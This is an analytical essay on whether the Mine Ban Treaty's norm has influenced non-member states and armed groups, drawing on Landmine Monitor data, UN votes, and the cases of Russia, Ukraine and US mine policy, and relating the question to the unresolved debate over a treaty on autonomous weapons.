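# Can norms on autonomous weapons reach states outside a treaty and armed groups? Evidence from the landmine ban

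## Who a weapons treaty binds and who it leaves out

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, or Ottawa Convention, is an agreement among states to give up anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on, touches or comes near them. Like any treaty, it binds only those who join. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have stayed out, and rebel movements cannot join. Supporters of the ban say it still changed the conduct of both. They say that governments outside the treaty stopped using or selling mines because the weapon had become shameful, and that some armed groups renounced it in writing.

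Whether the landmine ban's norm influences states and armed groups outside the treaty also matters for the debate over autonomous weapons. These weapons, once someone activates them, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Governments have argued about them for more than a decade, but no treaty on them exists, and some of the strongest military powers resist one. A treaty without those powers would be much more useful if its norm (a shared expectation about proper conduct, whether or not it is written into law) could still influence what they do.

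### What the ban demands

The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, as published by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), commits members "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer them, or to help anybody else do so. A member must destroy its stockpile within four years and clear the mined areas it controls within ten, though the other members can vote to extend the clearance deadline. It must report every year to the UN Secretary-General on the mines it holds, those it has destroyed and where mines remain. It must also punish anyone under its jurisdiction who breaks the ban. It may keep a small number of mines to train deminers. A state that joins must accept the whole treaty, because reservations are not allowed. It can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the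 six months run out, it stays a member until the war ends.

Whether a device counts as an anti-personnel mine depends on how it is set off. The ban excludes mines built to explode under a vehicle and charges that a soldier fires by cable or radio. *Anti-personnel mines* (Droege and Brehm, 2025), by two lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of the American Claymore, which is legally not a mine when fired that way. The ban does cover the same charge when it is rigged to a tripwire. It also covers mines that switch themselves off after a set time, which some governments defend as safe enough. The ban applies regardless of who built the device. *From the Middle East to West Africa* (Dresner, 2024) treats improvised mines, home-made devices that their victims set off, as a matter for the Mine Ban Treaty, although armed groups lay most of them.

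### Why its sponsors left the CCW

In the 1990s mines killed or injured an estimated 26,000 people a year, according to *Anti-personnel landmines*, a chapter of an online course on arms control. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Campaigners first sought a ban through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the usual place to negotiate one. The CCW is a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, and its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. Campaigners persuaded France to call for a CCW review conference, which ended in May 1996 with a revised set of rules on mines, Amended Protocol II. The protocol outlawed undetectable anti-personnel mines and tightened the rules on marking, recording and clearance, but it did not ban anti-personnel mines altogether.

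Canada hosted a meeting in Ottawa in October 1996 and called on governments to work for a total ban. A group of small and middle-sized states, including Austria, Norway, Mexico and South Africa, led the talks that produced a finished text within a year. The main military powers opposed the process. The United States became a full participant only for the last round, in Oslo in September 1997, where the pro-ban states overwhelmingly rejected its amendments, according to the Arms Control Association. The Oslo talks did not require consensus, so the United States could not hold up the text until it got its exceptions. The resulting treaty was strict, and 122 states signed it that December without the United States.

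The treaty has 162 members. Lebanon became the latest on 1 May 2026, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026). In March 2025 there were 164 members. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a notice from the demining charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG), lists three recent arrivals (Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga) and the first five withdrawals in the treaty's history. Every state in sub-Saharan Africa belongs, as does every state in the Americas except Cuba and the United States. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's official membership page, *Universalization*, counts 34 of the 50 states that ever produced anti-personnel mines as members. It also names six non-members (the five major ones above and South Korea) that together may hold tens of millions of mines.

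### The law that does bind armed groups

Only states can join the Mine Ban Treaty. Armed groups "lack legal capacity" to join such treaties, according to *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (Bongard and Somer, 2011). Bongard and Somer both worked for Geneva Call, which collects written pledges from armed groups to renounce mines, so they have a stake in the matter. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, still binds armed groups, because since 1949 it has included treaty rules for civil wars that apply to both sides.

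The basic treaty rule for civil wars is Common Article 3, so called because it appears in the same words in all four Geneva Conventions. It requires "each Party to the conflict" to treat humanely anyone who takes no active part in the fighting, and it bans murder, torture, hostage-taking and execution without a proper trial. The ICRC's *Commentary of 2016 Article 3* (2016) calls it the only provision of treaty law that binds worldwide in every civil war. Some earlier drafts bound each side only if the other complied. The ICRC objected that either side could then escape the duty by accusing its enemy of a breach, and the final text has no such condition. Governments had long feared that rules for rebels would give them legitimacy, so the article provides that applying it does not change the parties' legal status. But it does not mention mines or any other weapon.

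Other rules fill some of the gap. Additional Protocol II of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, which is separate from the CCW's mine protocol, binds armed groups that control enough territory to run sustained operations. Customary law grows out of the general practice of states and binds without a signature. Bongard and Somer note that an ICRC study found at least 140 customary rules that govern the conduct of armed groups. One of them concerns landmines. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Landmines (Rules 81–83)*, state that whoever uses landmines must take particular care to minimise their indiscriminate effects, in civil wars as much as in wars between states.

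The CCW's mine protocol, UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II* (1996), contains the most detailed mine rules for armed groups. In a civil war on the territory of a state that has joined the protocol, every party must apply it, including rebels. They may not aim mines at civilians or lay them where the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. They may not use anti-personnel mines that ordinary detectors cannot find. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines without a self-destruct mechanism must, with narrow exceptions, be inside a marked, fenced and guarded perimeter, and the force that laid them must clear them before it abandons the area. Parties must record where their mines are, hand over that information when the fighting stops, and clear or secure the areas they control. A state that has joined the protocol may not transfer mines to anyone except another state or its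 authorised agency.

A rebel commander who lays detectable mines around her camp would comply with the protocol if she fenced, marked, guarded and mapped the minefield and removed every mine before moving on. She would still breach the standard of the Mine Ban Treaty, which bans making, storing or using the mines at all, whereas the older law only restricts how, where and against whom fighters use them. The treaty also sets a deadline for clearance, whoever laid the mines. The case for a total ban rests partly on how rare such careful commanders are. A 1996 study for the ICRC, cited by Droege and Brehm, found that even professional armies had seldom marked and mapped their minefields as the law required.

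These extra duties fall on states alone. Some lawyers hope that the ban will become customary law that binds everyone, but a post on Völkerrechtsblog, an academic blog on international law, endorses the ICRC's label for it, "emerging custom", and concludes that it did not yet prevent the United States from reversing its mine policy. The ban reaches armed groups inside member states indirectly, because those states must make mine use a crime. But one more charge will probably not deter a rebel who already faces prison or worse for taking up arms. Armed groups used anti-personnel mines in ten member states, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Nobody routinely checks on armed groups under the older law either, because neither Common Article 3 nor Additional Protocol II includes a monitoring procedure.

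### Autonomous weapons, which have no treaty

*Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines autonomous weapons as weapons "capable of selecting and applying force to targets without human intervention". Read literally, this definition comes close to covering mines, which go off without anyone deciding at that moment to fire them. The landmine ban draws a similar line for the Claymore, which its members may lawfully use if a soldier fires it but not if the victim sets it off. With a mine, though, an inspector can usually see the tripwire or pressure plate.

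States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, first in meetings of experts and then, after a 2016 decision, in a formal group of governmental experts. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The group reached no consensus on whether to write a treaty. In 2024 it began work on a draft text, and the UN Secretary-General called for a treaty by 2026. The group's mandate runs out at the end of 2026, and the CCW's members considered what should follow at their review conference that November. Existing law therefore limits how states and armed groups may use autonomous weapons, much as general law limited the use of mines before 1997, but there is no ban on them comparable to the mine ban.

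### How to tell that a norm reached an outsider

A government that never joined the landmine ban may have laid no mines for ten years because the norm restrained it, or because it fought no war in which mines would have helped. The absence of mine-laying alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and much of the argument about the ban's influence fails for this reason.

A state can change its use, production, trade, stockpiles or official statements on mines without changing the others. An exporter may stop selling because its old customers joined the ban and no longer buy. A producer may close its assembly line because its depots are full. A government may praise the goal of a world without mines and still keep several million in storage. Statements are therefore the weakest evidence that the norm has influenced a state, and the destruction of a stockpile is among the strongest, because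 a later government can retract a speech or lift a moratorium far more easily than it can rebuild an arsenal. Restraint in use means most in a war where commanders wanted mines and did not get them.

Timing can also help test whether the treaty caused a state's restraint. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in October 1992, the same month the International Campaign to Ban Landmines was founded and five years before the treaty existed. The treaty cannot have caused that decision, though it may have helped to keep it in place. Restraint can also have other causes. For example, a state outside the ban that refuses to supply mines to rebels may be obeying the CCW's mine protocol, which forbids such transfers whether or not the state has joined the ban.

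The Völkerrechtsblog post observes that the American policy reversal drew an unusual amount of criticism, and it cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's idea that a rule exists where people criticise those who depart from it. Criticism seems to be a sound test of whether a norm exists, but it is a poor test of whether the norm influences the state being criticised, which may ignore the criticism.

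### When the well-behaved are the ones who sign

Written pledges are also subject to a selection effect, in which a pledge can appear to change conduct because those who signed were already likely to comply. In a hypothetical set of twenty armed groups, ten lay no mines because they depend on the goodwill of villagers who walk the same paths. The other ten lay twenty mines a month each. An organisation offers all twenty a pledge to give up mines, and eight of the first ten sign it, along with two of the heavy users, who want the good publicity. If the pledge has no effect and every group carries on as before, the ten signatories lay 40 mines a month between them, an average of 4 each, while the ten that refused lay 160, an average of 16. A researcher who compares the two averages will correctly report that signatories lay 75% fewer mines, but the difference will come entirely from which groups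 chose to sign.

Comparing each group with its own past solves this problem only if nothing else that affects mine use changed when the group signed. In the example, signatories averaged 4 before the pledge and 4 after, so the comparison correctly shows no effect. But suppose the two heavy users signed because they were entering peace talks, and stopped laying mines because of the ceasefire. The average would then fall from 4 to 0 even though the pledge had no effect. A convincing study would compare signatories with non-signatories in similar wars at a similar stage, but such pairs are hard to find. The same problem applies to states. Governments that saw little military use for mines had the least to lose by joining the ban, so a simple comparison of members with non-members overstates the treaty's effect.

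### Why casualty totals do not settle it

Casualty counts are the most widely quoted figures on mines. *Landmine Monitor*, the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. The rise is not a reliable measure of how the norm is faring, because the total covers mines of every type, including anti-vehicle mines, as well as unexploded cluster munitions and other remnants of war, such as artillery shells that failed to explode decades ago.

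Casualty counts can be a poor measure of new mine-laying. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602. The Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes a co-author of the Monitor who attributed the rise to civilians returning home after the war. Myanmar had a similar count, 1,891, but there both the army and its opponents were laying mines widely. Counts can also understate new mine-laying, since a newly mined front line may produce hardly any recorded victims if every civilian has fled.

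The casualty counts are also uncertain. The Monitor's preliminary data, published in June 2026, listed 745 casualties for Myanmar, from a single source. By November, that number had more than doubled. For Nigeria, the preliminary figure was 296, while the government reported 577 casualties of anti-personnel mines. UN data with the same total as the government's attributed a third of the incidents to airstrikes and artillery, which the Monitor doesn't count.

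Figures by type of device are more useful. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 833 recorded casualties in 2023, the most since 2011, and improvised mines caused more than any other type. But casualties are counted by the date of injury, so even these figures don't show when the mines were laid. Evidence of new use comes from the Monitor's separate findings on who has been laying mines, which rest on reports that the accused often contest. In July 2025, for example, Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member of the ban, of laying mines along their border, and Cambodia denied it.

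## How states outside the ban changed their use, production and trade of mines

In 1999, the year the Mine Ban Treaty took effect, the first *Landmine Monitor* found that 15 states had probably used anti-personnel mines. The report for 2008 and 2009 named only two, Russia and Myanmar, both outside the treaty. Part of this decline came from states that joined the treaty, and some of it has since reversed, but the treaty's supporters take it as a sign that the norm reached governments that never joined.

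The counts come from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which also lobbies for the ban. Its *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes the Monitor as a collection of publicly available information, not an inspection regime, and the Monitor's researchers do not report from war zones. If a government is not on the list, nobody produced good public evidence against it, but it may still have laid mines. Some of the evidence against listed governments is second-hand; the finding on North Korea, for instance, rests on media reports and on the South Korean authorities.

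### Which governments laid mines

The governments using mines in the late 1990s included some that had signed the treaty or would soon join it. Angola signed in December 1997 but kept laying mines in its civil war, and ratified only in 2002, after the war ended. Eritrea laid mines during its war with Ethiopia from 1998 to 2000 and joined the ban in 2001. Yugoslavia laid them in Kosovo and joined in 2003. The number of users outside the ban can therefore fall because former users join it, even if no state that remains outside has changed its conduct.

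The decline was also uneven. India and Pakistan, both outside the ban, carried out the largest mine-laying of the treaty's early years between December 2001 and mid-2002, when their armies faced each other along the border after an attack on the Indian parliament. The 2011 report listed Israel, Libya and Myanmar as users, and Syria soon joined them, but by 2021 only Myanmar was left.

| *Landmine Monitor* | Users outside the ban | Users among members |
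|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Part of a total of 15 probable users | The same total includes states that had signed but were not yet bound |
| 2009 | Myanmar, Russia | None confirmed |
| 2021 | Myanmar | None confirmed |
| 2025 | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia | Ukraine; Cambodia accused by Thailand, which it denies |
| 2026 | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia | Ukraine; unidentified users on the Thai-Cambodian border |

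The 2025 report, which covers mid-2024 to October 2025, lists four states outside the ban that used mines, and their purposes differed. Russia and Myanmar laid them in large wars. Iran's Revolutionary Guards reportedly laid them along the borders with Afghanistan and Pakistan, and North Korea along its borders with South Korea and China. The 2026 report came out on 24 November, and the Associated Press' account of it lists the same four states as users, along with Ukraine, a member of the treaty.

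Members of the mine ban treaty can formally ask one another, through the UN Secretary-General, to clarify their conduct. Thailand used this procedure with Cambodia after three Thai soldiers stepped on a mine on 16 July 2025, and Cambodia answered in October. Cambodia maintains that the mines were old, although a British mine expert who studied photographs of them judged that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. No member can use the procedure against Russia or Myanmar, which are outside the treaty, so other governments can only criticise them.

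A list of states also doesn't show how many mines each one laid. Russia appears once in both the 2009 and 2025 lists, yet the International Campaign to Ban Landmines describes the contamination of Ukraine as the product of the most widespread use of anti-personnel mines in decades. Far fewer governments used mines in 2025 than in 1999, but the number of mines laid may not have been much lower.

### Who still makes them

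Of the 50 or so states that have ever produced anti-personnel mines, the Monitor's 2025 report still lists 12 as producers, all of them outside the ban. Eight are in South and East Asia (China, India, Pakistan, Myanmar, Singapore, Vietnam and the two Koreas), and the others are Russia, Armenia, Iran and Cuba. Most of the states that stopped production did so as treaty members, with a legal duty to stop. With 34 past producers in the treaty and 12 states still listed as producers, only about four stopped without joining. The Monitor has put Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States in that group.

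The list of 12 also overstates current production. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be making or developing mines. The other eight are listed because they have not ruled out producing mines in future. Singapore, for example, may not have produced any for years, but it wants to keep the option.

The number of producers outside the ban may soon grow. Finland, Lithuania and Poland, which have all left the treaty, indicated in 2025 that they would begin making mines once they were out. In October 2026, Finland was moving to restart domestic production, according to *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026). Ukrainian social media posts suggest that companies and individuals in Ukraine, which is inside the treaty, are also making anti-personnel mines.

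### How the open trade ended

States outside the treaty changed their exports of mines more than their use or production, and most of that change came before the treaty. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called on all states to do the same, and Israel and Russia announced export moratoria in 1994. India, Pakistan, Singapore and South Korea adopted their own, and China restricted its exports. Cuba, Egypt and Vietnam declared that they no longer sold mines abroad. Since the mid-1990s the Monitor has found little trade beyond small illicit or unacknowledged transfers.

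The treaty came too late to cause most of these decisions, but it removed most of the potential customers for any exporter that later reconsidered. Members may not acquire mines, and with 162 members only 35 states remain as possible buyers. About a dozen of those are on the list of producers and have little need to import. An arms company outside the ban that wanted to return to the trade in 2026 would therefore have about two dozen potential customers, several of them small and at peace, and might stay out for commercial reasons alone.

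There has been almost no open trade in mines for about three decades, even during wars in Syria, Libya and Yemen, where someone would surely have bought them. This is starting to change. The United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in November and December 2024, apparently reversing its moratorium. Iran, which claims to have stopped exporting mines in 1997, recently advertised fragmentation mines for sale abroad.

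### What happens to a buyer with no seller

The end of the trade in mines can keep a government from laying them even if it rejects the norm completely. A hypothetical government with no mine factory might want 50,000 mines for a disputed border. On an open market, it could buy them for, say, $10 each, or $500,000 in total. If no one will sell, it can build its own production line. If the line costs $5 million and each mine then costs another $10 to make, the total is $5.5 million, or $110 a mine. At that price, the army may well use patrols, fences or cameras instead, even though the government's moral view of landmines has not changed.

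For a government that wants 5 million mines, the cost of the same production line adds only $1 to each mine, so it pays $11 instead of $10. The loss of supply therefore constrains small or poor buyers with modest needs the most, and hardly constrains a large military power.

Buyers without a factory can still use up old stock, ask an ally for mines or improvise them from fertiliser and scrap. The treaty can do very little about improvised mines, but it has made the other two options harder because 94 members have together destroyed more than 55 million mines that could otherwise have been passed on as surplus and used in other wars.

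The pattern of use in the 2025 report is consistent with supply affecting which states lay mines. All four outsiders that laid mines (Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia) are among the 12 listed producers, and none of the 19 non-producers then outside the ban was a confirmed user. If the four users had been drawn at random from the 31 outsiders, the chance that all four would be producers would be about 1 in 64.

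The pattern is therefore probably not a coincidence, but it does not establish which way the cause runs. Governments without factories might have laid mines if they could have bought them. Or governments that value mines may keep factories, while the rest have neither factories nor any wish to use mines. This second explanation is a selection effect, as with written pledges. Each explanation is probably true of some states. To separate them, a researcher would need to find governments that tried to buy mines and failed, but governments rarely publicise such failures.

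### The yearly vote at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has voted every year since 1997 on a resolution supporting the treaty, which regularly gives governments outside it a chance to state their view. In 1997, 142 states voted in favour, none voted against and 18 abstained. In December 2024, 173 voted in favour, one voted against and 14 abstained. At least 13 of the 173 were outside the treaty, because only 160 of its 164 members at the time had a vote in the Assembly (the other four, such as the Holy See, are not UN member states).

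The voting record shows less change than the totals suggest. Supporters made up 89% of the votes cast in 1997 and 92% in 2024, and the number of abstentions has stayed between 14 and 23. A core of 13 states abstained year after year, among them India, Pakistan, Iran, Israel, both Koreas, the United States and, until recently, Russia. These were also the governments whose conduct mattered most, and after 27 years of votes the treaty had hardly changed even their stated positions.

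When explaining their votes in 2024, Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea all said that they supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but could not join because of their particular security needs. Egypt and Iran also objected that the treaty's sponsors had negotiated it outside the UN. Singapore, which remains on the list of producers, voted in favour. It said that it opposed the indiscriminate use of mines but thought a blanket ban might be counterproductive.

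The International Campaign to Ban Landmines names 13 countries that voted for the resolution for some years before joining the treaty. They include Belarus, Nigeria, Sri Lanka and Türkiye, as well as Estonia and Finland, which have since left. Presumably many of the 13 voted yes because they already meant to join, so the votes may have had no effect on that decision.

A country's UN vote can also be cast by an envoy who does not represent the forces that control its mines. Myanmar was not among the states that abstained or voted against in 2024, although its army has used mines every year since the Monitor began. Its UN envoy has opposed the army since the 2021 coup.

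### Did the ban cause the restraint?

In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that a large group of states can set a standard by treaty even if the strongest powers stay out, and that states outside the treaty then have to justify their conduct against that standard. Under the older law, a government could defend a minefield as marked, fenced and militarily necessary. After 1997, most of the world treated any anti-personnel mine as wrong, so governments that used them were expected to explain why.

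States outside the ban that explain their mine policies publicly can end up bound by what they said. If a government tells the UN that it needs mines for one dangerous border, critics will quote that statement when it lays mines elsewhere. If it says that it has stopped exports, a later sale makes it look dishonest as well as cruel. On this account, the norm can gradually lead a state that refuses the treaty to give up exports, then production, then use in all but a few places.

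The statements of 2024 fit Bower's account well. The six governments that cited security needs accepted that the humanitarian aim was right and asked for an exemption. None defended anti-personnel mines as an ordinary weapon. However, this is evidence of what outsiders feel obliged to say, and India could make the same statement every November while still laying large numbers of mines.

Sceptics such as the American political scientist Daniel Drezner argue that states gave up a weapon they hardly needed. A minefield hinders the enemy, but it also blocks the advance of the army that laid it, and it is of little use unless soldiers watch it. A country with good artillery and no hostile neighbour lost almost nothing by accepting the ban. The governments that saw a need for mines, such as South Korea, India and Russia, stayed out. If the sceptics are right, low military value explains both why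 so many states joined and why many outsiders laid no mines.

Finland's reversal supports the sceptics, because Finland gave up the ban when it came to believe that mines were useful again. However, Finland was a member of the treaty until January 2026, so its earlier restraint was not that of a state outside the ban. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces did not regard anti-personnel mines as a critical and necessary capability. In 2025 the government decided to leave the treaty and bring them back. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* (roughly, "From dispensable to necessary?"), a case study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the invasion of Ukraine. The other causes it names include political shifts in Finland and the United States and Finland's own population and economy.

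Another possible cause is that wars between states were rare in the two decades after 1999. Long defensive minefields are most useful when two armies face each other across a front, so with fewer fronts, fewer governments would have laid mines even without the treaty. A better measure than the raw count would be the share that laid mines among states outside the treaty that were fighting a war in which mines would have helped. Calculating this would require many judgements about which wars to include, but the number of such states clearly fell after 1999 and rose again after 2022.

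### Who stopped, when, and whether they were at war

Several governments stopped laying mines when they stopped fighting. Angola did so in 2002, when its civil war ended. Nepal, which has not joined the ban, used mines against Maoist rebels until the two sides made peace in 2006. Russia was on the Landmine Monitor's list of governments using mines during its campaign in Chechnya, dropped off after the campaign ended in 2009, and returned in 2022. The end of the fighting can explain when each government stopped, without reference to a norm against mines.

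India's and Pakistan's conduct is harder to interpret. Neither has repeated the mine-laying of 2001 and 2002, and the Monitor recorded no new use by either government around their fighting in May 2025. This might reflect restraint, but mines would have been of little use in the 2025 fighting, which lasted four days and consisted largely of air, missile and drone strikes. India also had a practical reason to avoid another mine-laying operation, as its minefields had killed or injured hundreds of its own soldiers and civilians.

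Israel is a more interesting case because it was at war for most of the period that the 2025 report covers, yet the report does not list it as a user. It had made mines in the past, so the closure of the trade did not deprive it of the means. Sceptics can still argue that Israel refrained because its army was on the offensive in Gaza and Lebanon, where mines would have obstructed its own troops. To decide between this explanation and the influence of the norm, we would need to know whether commanders asked for mines and ministers refused. The United States, which fought long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq with millions of mines in storage, is the best-documented candidate for such a test.

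Iran and North Korea are evidence against the theory that peace alone explains why states outside the ban refrain from using mines. Neither was fighting a war on the borders where it laid mines. They used them against people crossing those borders, which mines can guard cheaply and around the clock. Almost every state has a border it would like to control, so peacetime demand for mines should be large, yet only these two outsiders appear to have used them this way in 2024 and 2025. Bower's account explains this better than the sceptics' does, although many governments would probably object to killing migrants and smugglers with mines even without the treaty.

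The case for an effect on states outside the ban is strongest for trade, where the norm required little sacrifice and the treaty changed the market as well as opinion. Exporters stopped in peacetime, mostly before the treaty, and no large arms industry depended on mines, which cost a few dollars each. This fits the sceptics' view, but they explain less well why the trade stayed closed for so long after 1997, when many governments could have resumed sales quietly and denied them. The treaty took away customers, and the stigma made the remaining business embarrassing.

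### Russia's mines in Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine tests all of these explanations under the worst conditions for the norm. Russia has never joined the ban, makes its own mines, and has spent years defending long front lines against infantry attack, the purpose for which anti-personnel mines are best suited. If the norm restrained a government even under these conditions, sceptics would find that hard to explain.

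The landmine ban has not stopped Russia, which is outside the treaty, from using mines. Since February 2022 Russian forces have used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Hundreds of people have been killed or injured. Researchers cannot reach the areas of active fighting, so no one has a full account of the number and location of the mines. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), an unsigned Global Rift article, reports that Ukraine's national mine action platform put the potentially contaminated area at about 132,076 square kilometres in February 2026. That is almost a quarter of the country, but the figure also covers unexploded shells and bombs, so it does not measure Russian mines alone.

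The supply channel could not have worked against Russia, because an embargo on mine sales has no effect on a country with its own factories and a large stock of old mines. Factory markings show that some of the mines date from Soviet times and that Russia made others later, some as recently as 2021. Global Rift reports that the 2026 Monitor again lists Russia among the apparently active producers.

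The MOB, one of the 13 types, shows how hard it can be to establish a breach of the ban's standard. It is a directional fragmentation mine that soldiers place and aim by hand. Like the Claymore, it falls under the ban only when its victim sets it off, either through a tripwire or through a seismic fuze, which reacts to footsteps. An investigator who finds a MOB without its fuze cannot tell how the soldiers meant it to go off. This uncertainty does not change the overall finding, given the other types used and the extent of the mining.

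Ukraine's conduct in the same war makes the result worse for supporters of the ban, because neither the norm nor the law kept mines off the battlefield when the military need was great enough. Ukraine is a member of the treaty and legally bound never to use anti-personnel mines. Posts by its soldiers indicate that they have used them too, though the scale is unclear. Ukraine has also been investigating reports that its forces fired mines by rocket into the area around Izium in 2022, while Russia occupied the city. In June 2024 it still told the other members that it was complying with its international obligations. A year later it declared the treaty suspended for the duration of the war, which the treaty does not allow.

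Bower's argument does not require perfect obedience, and traces of the standard remain even here. In 2022 Russian officials publicly accused Ukraine of scattering small "petal" mines over the city of Donetsk. They evidently expected the charge to damage Ukraine, which it could do only if the audience already thought such mines shameful. But Russia did not apply the norm to itself. Such an accusation shows that third parties accept the norm, but it is little evidence of whether the norm restrains the accuser.

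Russia's votes at the UN lagged behind its conduct. It had abstained on the treaty resolution since 1997, and in December 2022, ten months into the invasion, no state voted against it. The first vote against came in 2023, and in 2024 Russia was the only state to oppose the resolution. Russia had mined Ukraine on a vast scale for more than a year while continuing to abstain, so its votes in that period did not reveal the norm's failure.

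## The United States, from restraint to supplying mines

The United States refused to sign the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997, yet for the next 27 years it exported no anti-personnel mines, made no new ones and, as far as anyone knows, laid only one. Because it publishes its mine policies and the reasons for them, the pressure on it is easier to trace than the pressure on Russia or India. Its restraint began to weaken in November 2024, when the Biden administration announced that it would send mines to Ukraine.

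### Exports and use before the treaty

Landmine Monitor's *United States* (2020) counts more than 5.6 million American anti-personnel mines exported to 38 countries between 1969 and 1992. Deminers have reported finding American mines in at least 28 countries. Congress ended the trade in October 1992 with a moratorium, which it later extended several times. The moratorium was the work of Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont.

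American forces last used anti-personnel mines in large numbers in the 1991 Gulf War, when they scattered 117,634 of them over Iraq and Kuwait, mostly from aircraft. According to Landmine Monitor's briefing on the Ukraine transfers (2024), congressional auditors later found that commanders had been reluctant to use the mines because they worried that the mines would hamper their own movement and kill American or allied troops. American forces are known to have used only one anti-personnel mine since the war. Special operations troops used it in Afghanistan in 2002 while they waited for a helicopter to pick them up, according to Pentagon records cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026).

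### What each president allowed

American policy is based on a distinction between persistent and non-persistent mines that the treaty does not make. A persistent mine can stay live for decades, while a non-persistent mine blows itself up after a set time and, if that fails, is supposed to go dead when its battery runs down. The United States asked for an exemption for non-persistent mines during the treaty negotiations but did not get it.

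| Policy | Persistent mines | Non-persistent mines |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1996 | Use only in Korea's demilitarized zone | Use allowed |
| George W. Bush, 2004 | The same until 2010, then no use anywhere | Use allowed anywhere |
| Obama, 2014 | No use | Use only in Korea; no production; destroy stock not needed there |
| Trump, 2020 | No use | Use allowed anywhere; production allowed |
| Biden, 2022 | No use | Use only in Korea; no production or transfer; destroy stock not needed there |
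| Trump, 2025 (interim) | No use | Use allowed anywhere; production allowed; keep all usable stock |

Clinton restricted anti-personnel mines after abandoned and unmarked minefields had injured growing numbers of civilians and UN peacekeepers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024). He made an exception for the zone dividing North and South Korea, and a year later he cited Korea as his reason for not signing the treaty. His administration still aimed to join in 2006. Bush dropped that goal. His administration accepted that persistent mines did unacceptable harm, but its solution was to use mines with timers that would disable them.

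Obama's officials said they were looking for a way to join the treaty while keeping their commitments to South Korea. The Trump White House cancelled Obama's policy in 2020, saying it could put American troops at a "severe disadvantage". It also transferred the power to approve mine use, which the president had held since 1996, to the combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American forces in each region. They could approve mine use in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". Biden restored Obama's limits in June 2022, after a policy review, and again said the eventual aim was to join the treaty.

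No president since Clinton has loosened the limits on persistent mines, probably because newer, non-persistent mines serve most of the same military purposes. The rules on non-persistent mines have been reversed each time the White House has changed party since 2014.

The main factual dispute between Washington and the treaty's supporters is whether non-persistent mines are safe enough. The Pentagon maintains that a mine that reliably destroys itself poses no long-term danger. Landmine Monitor replies that such a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child while it is live, and that some fail to self-destruct. If, purely for illustration, 1% of the mines scattered in 1991 had failed, nearly 1,200 would have remained on the ground. Deminers would have had to treat every one as live, even if its battery was dead.

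### Why American forces laid so few

These policies cannot explain why the United States laid almost no mines. From 1996 to 2014, and again from 2020 to 2022, American policy allowed the military to use non-persistent mines outside Korea. The military had millions of them and fought in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq during those years. The need for presidential approval may have discouraged requests to use them, but the United States is not known to have used any after Trump removed that requirement.

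The evidence better supports the sceptics' explanation that the army did not want the weapon. Commanders were already reluctant to use mines in 1991, before the treaty existed or campaigners had organised against them. In Afghanistan and Iraq, American troops patrolled constantly among civilians, and minefields would have obstructed their own movement. A commander asking for mines and being refused would show the norm at work, but the auditors found nearly the reverse.

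The Claymore is a partial exception. American forces reportedly used Claymores in Afghanistan in 2009 and 2010, so they evidently had a use for a small fragmentation mine. American doctrine has long prohibited rigging them to tripwires anywhere except Korea. The treaty makes almost the same distinction, banning mines set off by the victim but allowing those fired by a soldier. But a soldier who fires the mine himself is also less likely to kill a comrade, so the American doctrine may have as much to do with protecting American troops as with the norm.

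### Allies, Congress and campaigners

Most American allies belong to the treaty, which forbids them to help anyone do what it bans. If Norwegian engineers were attached to an American brigade that wanted to close a valley with scattered mines, they could not lawfully plan the minefield or deliver the mines. The Americans would have to do that work themselves or choose another weapon. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Trump expansion of U.S. land mine use may cause more civilian casualties* (2020) argued that expected mine use was already hampering cooperation with allies for this reason. In 2010 about 45% of the usable American stock was outside the United States, so host governments may have had some influence too.

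Allies cared about the policy. Germany, Norway and Spain praised Biden's decision at the treaty meetings in Geneva where the United States announced it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy*. Cases in which an ally's refusal stopped the United States from laying a minefield are much harder to find, presumably because American commanders so rarely wanted to lay one. Allies could plausibly restrain American mine use, but their influence has hardly been tested.

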